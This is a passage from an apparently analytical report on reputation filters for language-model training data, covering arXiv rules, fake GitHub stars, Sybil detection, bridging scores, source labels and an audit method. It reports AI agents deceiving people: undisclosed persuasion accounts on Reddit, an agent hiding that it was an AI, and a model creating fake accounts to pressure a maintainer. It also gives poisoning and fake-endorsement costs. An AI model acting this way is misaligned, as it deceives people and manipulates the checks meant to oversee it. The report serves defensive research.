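The tools did solve a real problem. ClueBot NG, the most active of the bots, was removing over 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Without them, volunteers would have had to find and undo that damage by hand. The record shows that tools that work well against vandals can also drive away people they were never meant to stop, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia would have been better off without these tools.

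### arXiv's gates against machine-written papers

Language models have since made the same problem worse for sites that rely on volunteers to check contributions. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its latest rules, reports that monthly submissions grew from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In September 2026, arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

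arXiv has responded with two gates that work in different ways. Since January 2026, a new author has needed an *endorsement* from an established one, in almost the same sense as in this report. Gault (2026) explains that an academic email address had previously been enough. Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two new papers in a calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once.

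#### The moderators' case

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the cap in a statement that Gault quotes. He said a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up far more than their share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Moderators were also seeing more papers of very narrow scope and more single studies split into several papers. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough, so the complaint is about the papers themselves, whatever tools the authors used.

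This is a strong argument for limiting volume but a weaker one for asking who knows whom, since a well-connected author can submit a hundred thin papers as easily as a stranger can. The cap still needs something like the endorsement rule, because an author could otherwise evade a limit of two papers by opening another account. Having to find an endorser each time makes this harder, although a cheat could still use one accepted account to endorse others unless the rules limit how many newcomers each author can endorse.

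#### Who bears the cost

The cap affects only people who write a lot, and it treats a famous professor and a first-time author alike. The endorsement rule doesn't burden established authors. An academic address used to be enough, so the change probably most affects people who have one but don't know anyone who already posts on arXiv, such as students in small departments or in countries with few arXiv authors. To measure the effect, arXiv would have to compare newcomers who found an endorser with those who gave up, and check how good the second group's papers were.

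arXiv moderators also look more closely at new work by people whose earlier papers they delayed or declined, and may ask some of them to publish in conventional journals first. This is a reputation system based on arXiv's own judgements, and one mistaken decision can lead to others, just as early votes can influence later ones.

Critics say the cap might be unfair to some authors. Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit, so an author loses half of that month's allowance when moderators reject one paper. She agrees that the pressure is real, and reports that arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. But she objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers can spare, just when AI tools let researchers legitimately do more. In Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026),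 prolific authors say there are good explanations for their output.

Authors with many collaborators can avoid the limit more easily. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. A researcher who works alone doesn't have that option. A rule that looks the same for everyone may therefore still favour people with many connections.

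Submissions to arXiv showed no sign of slowing in the first month under the cap. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education. Doubling in two years works out to about 3% growth a month. One month is too short to judge by, and who is submitting could change even if the total stays steady. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

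arXiv also has a penalty that depends on what a paper contains. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports, but only if the evidence is incontrovertible, such as citations to papers that don't exist. A newcomer with no contacts can satisfy this rule simply by checking the paper. The high standard of proof protects honest authors, but it also means that the rule can't stop papers that are merely dull or trivial, which make up much of the moderators' load.

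#### Vouching for open-source contributors

Open-source software projects face a similar imbalance when they accept code from strangers, since a program can write a proposed change in seconds and a volunteer may need an hour to review it. Vouching systems such as Vouch and the one on the code-hosting site Tangled apply the idea behind arXiv's endorsement rule to these projects. In graph-score terms, a project's maintainers are the seeds, and a newcomer gets in only with a link from someone the maintainers trust.

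The harm to an honest outsider depends on how many projects apply the same decision. A programmer whom one project ignores can try another if every project keeps its own list. When projects copy each other's lists, a contributor trusted by one respected project gains entry to many, but someone with no contacts in that circle may be shut out of all of them. Sharing lists saves maintainers work, but it makes the system more like a single training filter.

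### From standing on a platform to a place in training data

How much of these gaps would reach a model depends first on whether the filter scores authors or individual texts. On Stack Overflow, women in the balanced sample wrote about a third of the answers. If their answers were as good as the men's and attracted votes at the same rate, a filter that kept the best-rated answers would take about a third of them from women. A filter that kept everything by the users with the most points would take less than a third from women, because points add up across all of a user's posts and the average man had posted twice as many answers.

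The DCLM classifier learned from votes on individual answers, so the first case is closer to current practice. If voters favoured famous names, as the reviewers of Smith and Inoua's paper did, the bias could affect which examples the classifier learned from. But the classifier would then score an unknown author who wrote like a famous one just as highly. The name experiment is therefore much more relevant to filters that use follower counts or link scores than to imitation classifiers.

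Gates and hostile treatment act before any filter does, by changing what people write. When a newcomer leaves Wikipedia after one rejected edit, the improvements that person would have made are never written, and no filter can restore them. The loss may spread through classifiers that take Wikipedia as a model of good writing. arXiv's rules are less final, because an author without an endorser can post the paper on a personal site. But few pages are likely to link to that site, so a crawler or filter that relies on link scores may miss it.

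The effect on a model's values is less certain, because a filter can exclude a group without excluding any distinctive opinions. The follow-back experiment is the most worrying because political parties differ in their opinions by definition, and Jiang and colleagues' models learned those differences from Democratic and Republican tweets. A shortage of women among those who answer programming questions would probably change a model's opinions much less, unless the same filter also removed women's writing on other subjects.

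## Field data on bought endorsements and fake accounts

Sybil defences work only if fake accounts get few endorsements from honest people. This condition can fail badly, and fake accounts on one large social network had more than a hundred real users as friends on average. Endorsements are also cheap to buy, and GitHub stars cost as little as ten cents each. AI agents have since begun to earn endorsements from people who don't know they are dealing with a machine.

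### Fake stars on GitHub

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched a public record of GitHub activity for stars that didn't reflect genuine interest. The record contains 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Merchants sell stars in batches, groups of users trade them, and at least one company has offered gifts for them, so some fake stars come from real people.

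The researchers' tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns. One is the throwaway account, which stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. The other is a coordinated group of accounts. StarScout flags a group of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories if each repository got stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. Merchants have trouble avoiding this pattern because they reuse accounts for many customers and promise quick delivery.

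Throwaway accounts gave 1.06 million of the suspected fake stars and coordinated groups gave 4.93 million. Together they make up 1.8% of all stars in the record. A project with fake stars hasn't necessarily bought any, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues counted a repository as part of a campaign only if fake stars exceeded 10% of its total and, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of its new stars. This left 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts.

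#### How reliable the count is

Outsiders can't prove that a star is fake, so the researchers tested StarScout indirectly. It found 81% of the 847 repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts in a known malware campaign. To estimate false alarms, they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub, which takes down fraudulent ones. About 90% of the flagged repositories were gone by January 2025, compared with 5% of randomly chosen repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

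So most of the flagged repositories were probably fraudulent. The evidence on accounts is weaker, because the 43% that remained could be well-disguised fakes or honest users. The total of six million is also less certain than the campaign figures, because of the repositories flagged for throwaway accounts before the two campaign tests, only 14% had disappeared.

#### What the stars were for, and whether they worked

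Fake-star campaigns surged in 2024 and peaked in July, when they involved about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. Of the projects in these campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days. The names of the deleted ones suggest that they offered pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, probably as bait for malware. A training dataset would include such a project only if someone collected the data during those few days. Of the surviving repositories that the researchers examined, 23% were spam or phishing and 17% were AI projects, many of them connected to academic papers or start-ups.

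Bought stars attracted little real attention. In a statistical model of monthly star counts, 1% more fake stars in one month went with 0.07% more real stars in the next month and 0.03% more in the month after. For 1% more real stars, the increases were 0.36% and 0.15%. After two months, the effect of fake stars turned slightly negative. This suggests that buying stars is a poor way to build a following, though it doesn't prove that fake stars put people off, since people who buy stars may also run worse projects. But a project can still pass a training filter that uses a raw star count, even if its fake stars attract nobody.

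### What it costs to pass a five-star filter

The star filter tested for SantaCoder required only 5 stars. In July 2024, He and colleagues found merchants charging from $0.10 to about $2 per star. The smallest order on their list was 20 stars at $0.12 each, so $2.40 would buy enough stars to pass both this filter and the one used for Step 3.5 Flash, which required more than 10. An attacker could also open five free accounts and use them to get any number of projects past the SantaCoder filter.

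StarScout can't show how often people do this. It excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, and five accounts are too few to count as a coordinated group. GitHub might catch these accounts using private information such as IP addresses. Raising the filter's cut-off would help little, because 100 stars cost about $10 from the cheapest seller, and it would remove many more honest projects.

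### Sybils on Renren

A seeded score should be harder to fool than a star count, as long as the fakes have few attack edges (links from honest accounts). *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) tested this on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. It examined the friendships of 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as sybils.

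Only about 20% of these accounts were friends with another sybil, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as under 30%. Those with sybil friends formed 7,094 separate clusters, and every cluster had more links to real users than among its own members. The largest contained 63,541 sybils, with about 135,000 friendships among them and 9.8 million with real users. Its average member was friends with 155 real users and about four other sybils.

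Detectors such as SybilGuard look for a sparse boundary around sybils, but Renren's sybils had none. In the graph alone, a sybil with 155 real friends looks much like a sociable person. The attack-edge bound still holds, but with nearly 10 million attack edges, it allows the fakes a lot of trust.

The sybils got these friends through software, including one program that cost $37, which attackers used to find popular users and send many friend requests. Real users accepted only 26% of sybils' requests, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. The software sometimes picked another sybil by mistake, because successful sybils were popular too, and sybils accepted almost every request. Yang and colleagues think this explains most of the links between sybils. These links appeared at random times, whereas attackers who wanted their accounts to support each other would probably have linked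 them at the start.

The study covers only the sybils that Renren caught. The researchers' own detector found about 100,000 of them. It looked for accounts whose friends mostly didn't know each other, so it might have missed tightly connected groups of sybils. But Renren had caught the other 560,000 by earlier methods, so the detector's bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The sybils were much easier to identify by their behaviour than by their position in the graph. In a test on 1,000 sybils and 1,000 real users, a few simple rules identified 98.7% of the sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. The rules used how often an account sent friend requests, how many were accepted, and how many of its friends were friends with each other. Renren could see rejected requests, but a developer with only a public graph can't.

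### SybilRank at Tuenti

SybilRank, which spreads trust from seeds for a limited number of rounds, did much better at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues ran it on an August 2011 snapshot of the whole network, which had 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They divided the network into 595 communities and inspected four accounts in each. The accounts that passed became the seeds.

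The researchers then inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Further up, the share fell to about 50% and then 10%. Only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported for abuse were fake, so Tuenti's staff could find 18 times as many fakes per account checked by working through the lowest 200,000 instead.

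Cao and colleagues give two reasons why Tuenti differed from Renren. People could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every fake account started with a link to whoever had invited it. Tuenti's fakes also had many links to each other, which makes them easier for SybilRank to find.

The two studies also measured different things. The Tuenti figures give the share of low-ranked accounts that were fake, but Tuenti kept the number of higher-ranked fakes confidential. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that fakes with many real friends can rank high, so SybilRank could be very accurate at the bottom of the list and still miss sybils like Renren's.

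A training filter would also lack two safeguards that Tuenti had. The researchers excluded very new accounts, because new users have few friends and would have looked fake. Tuenti had staff to check an account before suspending it. A filter that automatically dropped everything written by the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts would have removed the writing of about 20,000 real people.

#### A second test, less than three years later

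In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) ran SybilRank at Tuenti again, on accounts active in February 2014. Only 43% of a sample from the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Some higher-ranked fakes had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254.

The two results aren't fully comparable, since the second snapshot covered only active users and the 43% comes from a sample of 100 accounts. Tuenti was also using SybilRank by then, so it may already have removed the fakes that were easiest to detect, and attackers may have adapted. Whatever the cause, a defence that is very accurate at first may become less accurate over time.

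Íntegro, the paper's new method, achieved 95% in the same part of its own ranking. It predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fakes, using details such as their number of friends, and gives less weight to all of those users' friendships, so less trust reaches the fakes. An honest person whose friends accept everyone would presumably also lose some trust.

Boshmaf and colleagues also report that an attacker could buy links to 1,000 users for $26 or less. That is less than three cents per attack edge, so an attacker could afford many.

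### Accounts run by AI

The data from Renren and Tuenti predate today's language models. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents could keep consistent identities for long periods, find receptive communities and win followers there. The agents could also vary what they write and when they post, and so evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. StarScout's search for coordinated groups is one such detector.

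Much of this is a forecast, and merchants would still have to deliver stars on time, which leaves a pattern no matter how realistic the accounts are. But someone who only wants to get their own text into training data has no delivery deadline and can spread the endorsements over months.

#### Karma from real voters

The clearest evidence that AI accounts can earn a reputation comes from a University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the researchers' accounts collected over 10,000 karma between November 2024 and March 2025, and that the forum's users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, for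 an average of at least 5.6 karma per comment.

The Reddit answers that helped train the DCLM classifier needed a score of at least 5. We can't tell how many of the Zurich accounts' comments would have met that threshold, because the answers came from a different forum and a few popular comments may have earned much of the accounts' karma. A researcher also reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were not fully autonomous.

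Unlike bought stars, this karma came from real people voting for comments they liked, so checking the voters' identities would not have removed it. Whether a filter should keep such comments depends on its purpose. They may be good examples of clear argument, but they would mislead a developer who used upvoted text to learn what people think.

#### Reputation earned through code

Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent called "Kai Gritun" that proposed over 100 code changes to open-source projects in two weeks. The agent did not disclose that it was an AI, and major projects, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, accepted some of the changes. It then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. If a reputation score counted accepted changes as endorsements,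 the agent would have gained links from the kind of established project that would make a good seed.

In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model created fake accounts to pressure a project's maintainer into accepting its code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

These cases involve few accounts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves "swarm" for several agents that share information, adapt to feedback and pursue a common aim with some autonomy, and distinguishes swarms from campaigns in which people direct the AI. By that definition, neither the Zurich accounts nor a lone agent like Kai Gritun was a swarm. The evidence shows that individual AI accounts can earn endorsements, but not yet that thousands can do so together undetected.

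The response to AI accounts could also hurt honest outsiders. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts flood social media, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Celebrities and established organisations would then get more attention and ordinary people less. A developer who tightened a reputation filter in response to AI-written web pages would risk the same effect in training data.

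### How few documents an attacker needs

Some groups already seem to be publishing for web crawlers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit, which Schroeder and colleagues take as a sign that it mainly targets the crawlers that collect text for language models.

An attacker may need to get only a little text past a filter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

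If this holds for larger models, the percentage of fraud a filter removes is a poor measure of its safety. A filter that stopped 99% of an attacker's 25,000 documents would still let 250 through. A star filter might not stop any, because it scores whole repositories, and the attacker could put all 250 files in one project with $2.40 worth of stars. Later steps, such as removing near-duplicates or scoring the text itself, might still remove them.

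Changing a model's general opinions probably takes much more text than planting a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Tice and colleagues added roughly 5 billion tokens of documents, about 1% of the pretraining data, to change a model's answers. That is far too much text to add unnoticed through a few starred projects, though it might be possible through a large network of websites.

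## Tests of alternatives to a single reputation cut-off

Developers have at least four alternatives to ranking every author by endorsements on one list and dropping everyone below a cut-off. They can correct the scores so that each group gets a set share, reward text that opposing groups both approve of, tell the model where each text came from, or rank authors only within their own community. Researchers have trained language models to test source labels and some kinds of quota. They have tested corrected scores only on rankings, and approval by opposing groups mainly on notes that fact-check social media posts.

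### Correcting the score

In the two-group example, group B, with 20% of the authors, got 20% of the PageRank score once 43% of restarts landed there. Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, automate this adjustment. They set a target φ for a group's share of the total score, then look for restart probabilities d(j) that satisfy

Σ d(j) · q(j) = φ.

The sum runs over all nodes j, and q(j) is the share of the score that the group would get if every restart landed on j. Many sets of probabilities usually satisfy this condition, so the method uses the one whose scores are closest to those of ordinary PageRank.

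Some targets are impossible to meet, because the equation has a solution only if q(j) is at least φ for some node and at most φ for another. In the two-group example, q(j) is 8% for authors in A and 36% for authors in B, so no choice of restarts can raise B's share of the score above 36%. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues came close to such a limit in a network of 13,015 computer scientists linked by joint papers, where women were 17% of the authors and had 16% of the score. For targets of 40% or more, the method had to put all the restarts on a few unusual authors, and the scores differed greatly from ordinary PageRank.

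A second method makes every node pass a fraction φ of its score to the group and the rest to everyone else, however its own links are split between them. Suppose φ is 20%, the group is B, and an author in A has 20 links, one of which goes to B. In the simplest version, that link carries 20% of the author's score instead of 5%. An author with no links to B spreads the 20% over all of B's members.

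This makes the result much less sensitive to the seeds. In the two-group example, B would get 17% of the score even with every seed in A, compared with 8% under ordinary seeded PageRank. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that only methods of this kind treat the groups fairly from every starting node.

PageRank can be divided fairly between two groups overall but very unevenly when restarts go only to chosen seeds. In a network of 92 books on US politics, with links between books that people bought together, left-leaning books were 47% of the total and had 46% of the PageRank. But when all restarts landed on one left-leaning book, over 80% of the score that spread through links typically went to left-leaning books. When they landed on a book in the other group, the share was typically under 20%. A developer who chose a few of these books as seeds would largely decide how the score was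 divided between the groups.

#### What the correction costs

When the target for women among the computer scientists was 30%, the restart method left the top seven names unchanged and moved the highest-ranked woman from 22nd to 8th. The method that changes each node's endorsements put five women in the top ten, including one who had previously ranked 38th.

We can't tell from this which ranking is more accurate. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measure the loss as the distance from ordinary PageRank and have no independent measure of merit. If ordinary PageRank undervalues a group, part of that distance is an improvement. In a network of 1,222 political blogs, for instance, left-leaning blogs were 48% of the total but had 33% of the PageRank. They linked to right-leaning blogs at 28% of the rate expected by chance, while right-leaning blogs linked to them at 4%. As in the two-group example,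 the group that linked more to the other lost score to it.

*FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) describes a method that stays closer to ordinary PageRank scores than earlier methods do. It runs one round of PageRank, adjusts the scores as little as possible to restore each group's target share of the total, and repeats. It works for any number of groups and took at most 10% longer than ordinary PageRank, while earlier methods could take over 50 times as long. When ordinary PageRank already met the target, the new method changed nothing, whereas earlier methods typically moved about half of the total score.

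They also show why a developer shouldn't just correct the scores once at the end. On the network of political books, they raised one group's share of the total score from 47% to 90% by adding the same amount to each of its books and taking the total added from the other group. This left 37 of the other group's 49 books with a score of zero, so any cut-off would remove them. Their own method left no books at zero in this case, but it can produce zeros in others, so they offer an optional minimum score for each node.

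#### Who defines the groups

All these methods require a group label for each node. Software guessed the computer scientists' genders from their names, but most web pages carry even less information about their authors. Someone also has to decide which divisions matter and what share each group should get.

Fraudsters can also exploit group labels by falsely claiming membership. Under the method that changes each node's endorsements, every member of the group receives some restarts, plus a share from authors who link to nobody in the group. Fakes that pass as members would get both without any attack edges, so the bound on what fakes can collect would fail. The restart method has a similar weakness, because a ring of fakes that claims membership and links only to itself has a q(j) of 100%, which makes it an efficient place to put restarts. A developer could prevent this by allowing restarts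 only on nodes that someone has checked.

### Rewarding agreement across a divide

X's Community Notes avoids the need for group labels by inferring people's viewpoints from their votes. Volunteers write notes to appear beneath misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system, predicts how user u will rate note n as

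r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is how lenient the user is. The numbers f(u) and f(n) place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the user and note are on the same side. The note's *intercept*, i(n), measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and shared viewpoint explain. X uses the intercept to decide whether to show the note.

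A computer fits all these numbers to the ratings at once. Users who consistently rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that this requires no data other than the votes. The fitting procedure penalises large numbers, and penalises intercepts much more heavily than viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever the ratings allow it.

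#### A worked example

Suppose that every rater has average leniency and a viewpoint of +1 or −1, that a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and that μ is 0.5. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints. We ignore the small effect of the penalties where both sides have voted.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept |
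|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Liked by both sides | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Rated by one side only | 20 of 20 | no ratings | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 |

*Birdwatch* labels a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. Only the second note passes, although a filter based on the percentage of approving votes would accept all three. For the partisan note, a viewpoint of 0.5 predicts every rating exactly without any contribution from the intercept. For the third note, any intercept and viewpoint that add up to 0.5 fit the votes equally well, and the heavier penalty on the intercept keeps it small.

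#### Manipulation

The same example shows that requiring agreement makes it harder for an attacker to promote a partisan text than to block a popular one. If fake accounts first vote with the −1 side on other notes until the model assigns them that viewpoint, the attacker needs 40 of them to rate the partisan note helpful before it is shown, four times the number of honest raters on that side. Only three are needed to hide the note that both sides liked, because it was just above the threshold.

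*Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes defences that X has added and this simple model leaves out, including detecting groups of users who rate together and waiting for more ratings before settling a note's status. Research on the system's performance is mixed. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) cites one study reporting that notes reduce engagement with misleading posts, another reporting that the system is vulnerable to biased raters and manipulation, and a third warning that raters' reluctance to make an effort could undermine it. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both sides can share a mistake.

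#### Views that never win support across the divide

A bridging score treats the two sides of the main divide alike, so it would reject text that only A's members liked as well as text that only B's members liked, even though A is four times larger.

Smaller groups may get less protection. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official model uses a single number for viewpoint "to avoid overfitting", though X expects to add dimensions as it gets more data. Suppose 2% of raters belong to a religious minority spread evenly across the main divide. If all of them reject a note that 95% of everyone else finds helpful, the note's intercept is still about 0.43, high enough for X to show it. A note that only the minority finds helpful would get an intercept of −0.48.

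Using this method as a training filter would therefore tilt a model towards views that the two largest camps share. Whether that counts as a side effect on the model's values depends on what the developer wanted. The method also needs people in both camps to rate the same text, with the option to reject it. Links, follows and stars record only approval, and most web pages have no votes. Reddit's downvotes could supply the disapproval, but a developer would need each user's votes, not just each post's total.

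### Labelling the source instead of dropping it

A developer can also keep the text and label it with information about its source. The team that found that star filtering hurt SantaCoder did this in its next model, StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters. For a random fifth of the code files, the team added a label at the start showing which of five ranges the project's star count fell into, from none to over 1,000. The model could thus learn how popular and unpopular code differ while training on both.

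Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a similar idea on web text with a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. For the last 10%, they removed the domain names so that the model would also work without them.

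After 160 billion tokens, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per condition, but the labels also helped at three other model sizes and on two other datasets.

#### Which labels help

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of label, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The next table gives average scores from both studies. The studies used different tasks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

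| Label in front of each document | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 | – |
| Random code for each domain | 56.7 | – |
| Ending of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2 | – |
| Detailed topic written by a model | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | – | 46.7 |
| Detailed quality score | – | 47.3 |
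| Quality score in three levels | – | 46.6 |

The random codes worked as well as the real domain names. The labels apparently help by showing which documents share a source, which lets the model learn what that source is like. Domain labels also help resist fraud, because they contain no endorsements, so bought links can't improve them.

StarCoder's five ranges of stars may have been too coarse to speed up training, since detailed labels helped and broad ones mostly didn't. But in *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) got large gains from only five quality levels assigned by a language model. When they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with labels on its mathematics and code documents, its average score rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

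The results may differ because of how the models were tested. Fan and colleagues left the label empty during tests, whereas Cui and colleagues could put a quality label before the question. Without a label, Cui and colleagues' models did about as well as ordinary ones. Broad labels may therefore let a model produce its better work on request without helping it learn faster. Cui and colleagues' labels came from a model's judgement, so their results don't show that labels based on reputation would do as well.

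#### Steering a model by source

Source labels also affect how a model behaves. Gao and colleagues put a web address before the commonsense questions they asked their finished model. It answered 60.9% correctly when the address was factmonster.com, a trivia site, 53.6% when it was 4chan's message boards, which are known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. When asked to generate text freely after Wikipedia's address, it produced text that was much less toxic than an ordinary model's with no address.

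Filtering out 4chan would decide once, for every user, whether the model uses it. Labeling it instead allows that choice to be made after training, but also lets someone with direct access to the model ask for 4chan's style. Gao and colleagues didn't study how labels interact with post-training, and their closest measure of values was toxicity.

#### Can a model learn to distrust a source?

For labels to replace a filter, the model should learn less from unreliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using made-up names for famous people. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about whom each name stood for, along with questions and answers about the people. Statements marked with one random tag always fitted the answers, and statements marked with another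 never did.

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, with no questions to show which were right. The model absorbed more from the statements with the reliable tag, although nobody had told it what the tags meant. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

But the effect was small, and the model still absorbed some of the unreliable source's claims. In one test, it learned more from text with a tag it had never seen than from text with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a clearer result. When two news sources described the same chatbots differently, trained models gave the answer from the source that had more often matched other examples in the data.

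In both experiments, a source was reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. *Formality is Favored* (2024) proposes that models prefer claims in the style of newspapers and scientific reports because such text tends to agree with other text. If so, a model might also learn to distrust an honest minority that contradicts most pages. Labels would keep the minority's text in the dataset but could reduce its influence much as a filter would.

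A trained model can still be swayed by a source it has been told is unreliable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's answer. They shifted towards that answer even when told the predictor was no better than chance or always wrong.

#### What labels cost

The final phase without labels is essential. When Gao and colleagues left it out, the average score in tests without labels fell to 50.3%, well below ordinary training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, suggests that labels may also make a model worse at identifying the type of text from a short prompt. This disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts.

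Labeling documents also leaves open how much text to train on. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, DCLM's full pipeline keeps only 2.1% of its original pool, and few developers could afford to train on the rest. They would still need to sample, either at random or by quota. Labels are still practical for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a pretraining run that put labels for content type, language, domain and source in front of each document.

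Fraud is the greatest weakness of labels, because they don't exclude any documents. An attacker who needs only 250 malicious documents in the dataset would get them all in. With star labels, the attacker could also buy a better reputation, since 20 stars cost $2.40 and move a project from StarCoder's lowest range to its third. Labels therefore work best alongside a separate check for malicious text.

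### Quotas within communities

A quota replaces the single cut-off with one for each community. If a filter keeps the top 10% of authors in A and the top 10% in B, B makes up 20% of admitted authors regardless of where the seeds are. In the two-group example with every seed in A, B's cut-off score would be 35% of A's. The filter would still use endorsements, but only to choose among members of the same community.

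In the closest tests on training data, *Hubs or Fringes* fixed the shares of central and peripheral hosts, and Wettig and colleagues fixed the shares of topics and formats. Both approaches helped models with a billion or more parameters, so fixing shares in advance doesn't have to make a model worse. But neither experiment set quotas by who wrote the text or measured the model's opinions.

If communities differ in quality, a quota would admit text from a community full of spam at the same rate as text from a careful one, so the developer should remove obvious spam first. A minimum standard for the text itself would also help, as long as it doesn't recreate the imbalance the quota was meant to remove.

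Giving each community a quota also requires someone to define the communities. Software can find communities in a graph, but Viswanath and colleagues showed that such software also picks out rings of fake accounts. The quotas would then reserve places for each detected ring.

An attacker can also take over an existing community. Suppose a craft forum has 1,000 pages and a quota of 10%, so 100 pages enter the training data. The attacker adds 200 pages that endorse one another heavily enough to outrank the honest ones. The quota rises to 120 pages, and the fake pages fill all of it. The same 200 pages would barely affect honest authors under a single cut-off for the whole web. Quotas therefore need trusted seeds in each community, and probably a limit on how fast new members can gain places.

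### How to audit a reputation filter

Anyone who uses a reputation filter can check it in four steps. The first three need no model training.

1. *Compare admission rates by group.* Find authors whose group is known, for example from "about" pages, and work out what share of each group's text passes at several cut-offs. With even restarts, the filter in the two-group example admitted 11.3% of A and 4.7% of B. A sample of 1,000 authors from each group would measure that gap to within about 2.4 percentage points, but with 100 from each, the margin of error would be larger than the gap. Then have people rate a sample of the text without seeing the author or score, to check whether the groups differ in quality.

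2. *Move the seeds.* Compute a separate score from each community's seeds. A score from mixed seeds is a weighted average of these, so the auditor can try any mixture without running PageRank again. In the two-group example, moving half of the restarts from A to B raised B's admission rate about ninefold. A swing that large means that the choice of seeds is deciding who gets in. If the filter uses votes from one site, repeat the test with votes from another.

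3. *Inject fakes.* Add simulated fake accounts to a copy of the graph, and vary how many endorsements they get from honest accounts. Place some near the seeds and some in small communities, where they may do the most damage. Using market prices for stars or follows, estimate what it would cost to get 250 documents through. If a defence raises that cost, count how many honest newcomers and small communities it removes as well.

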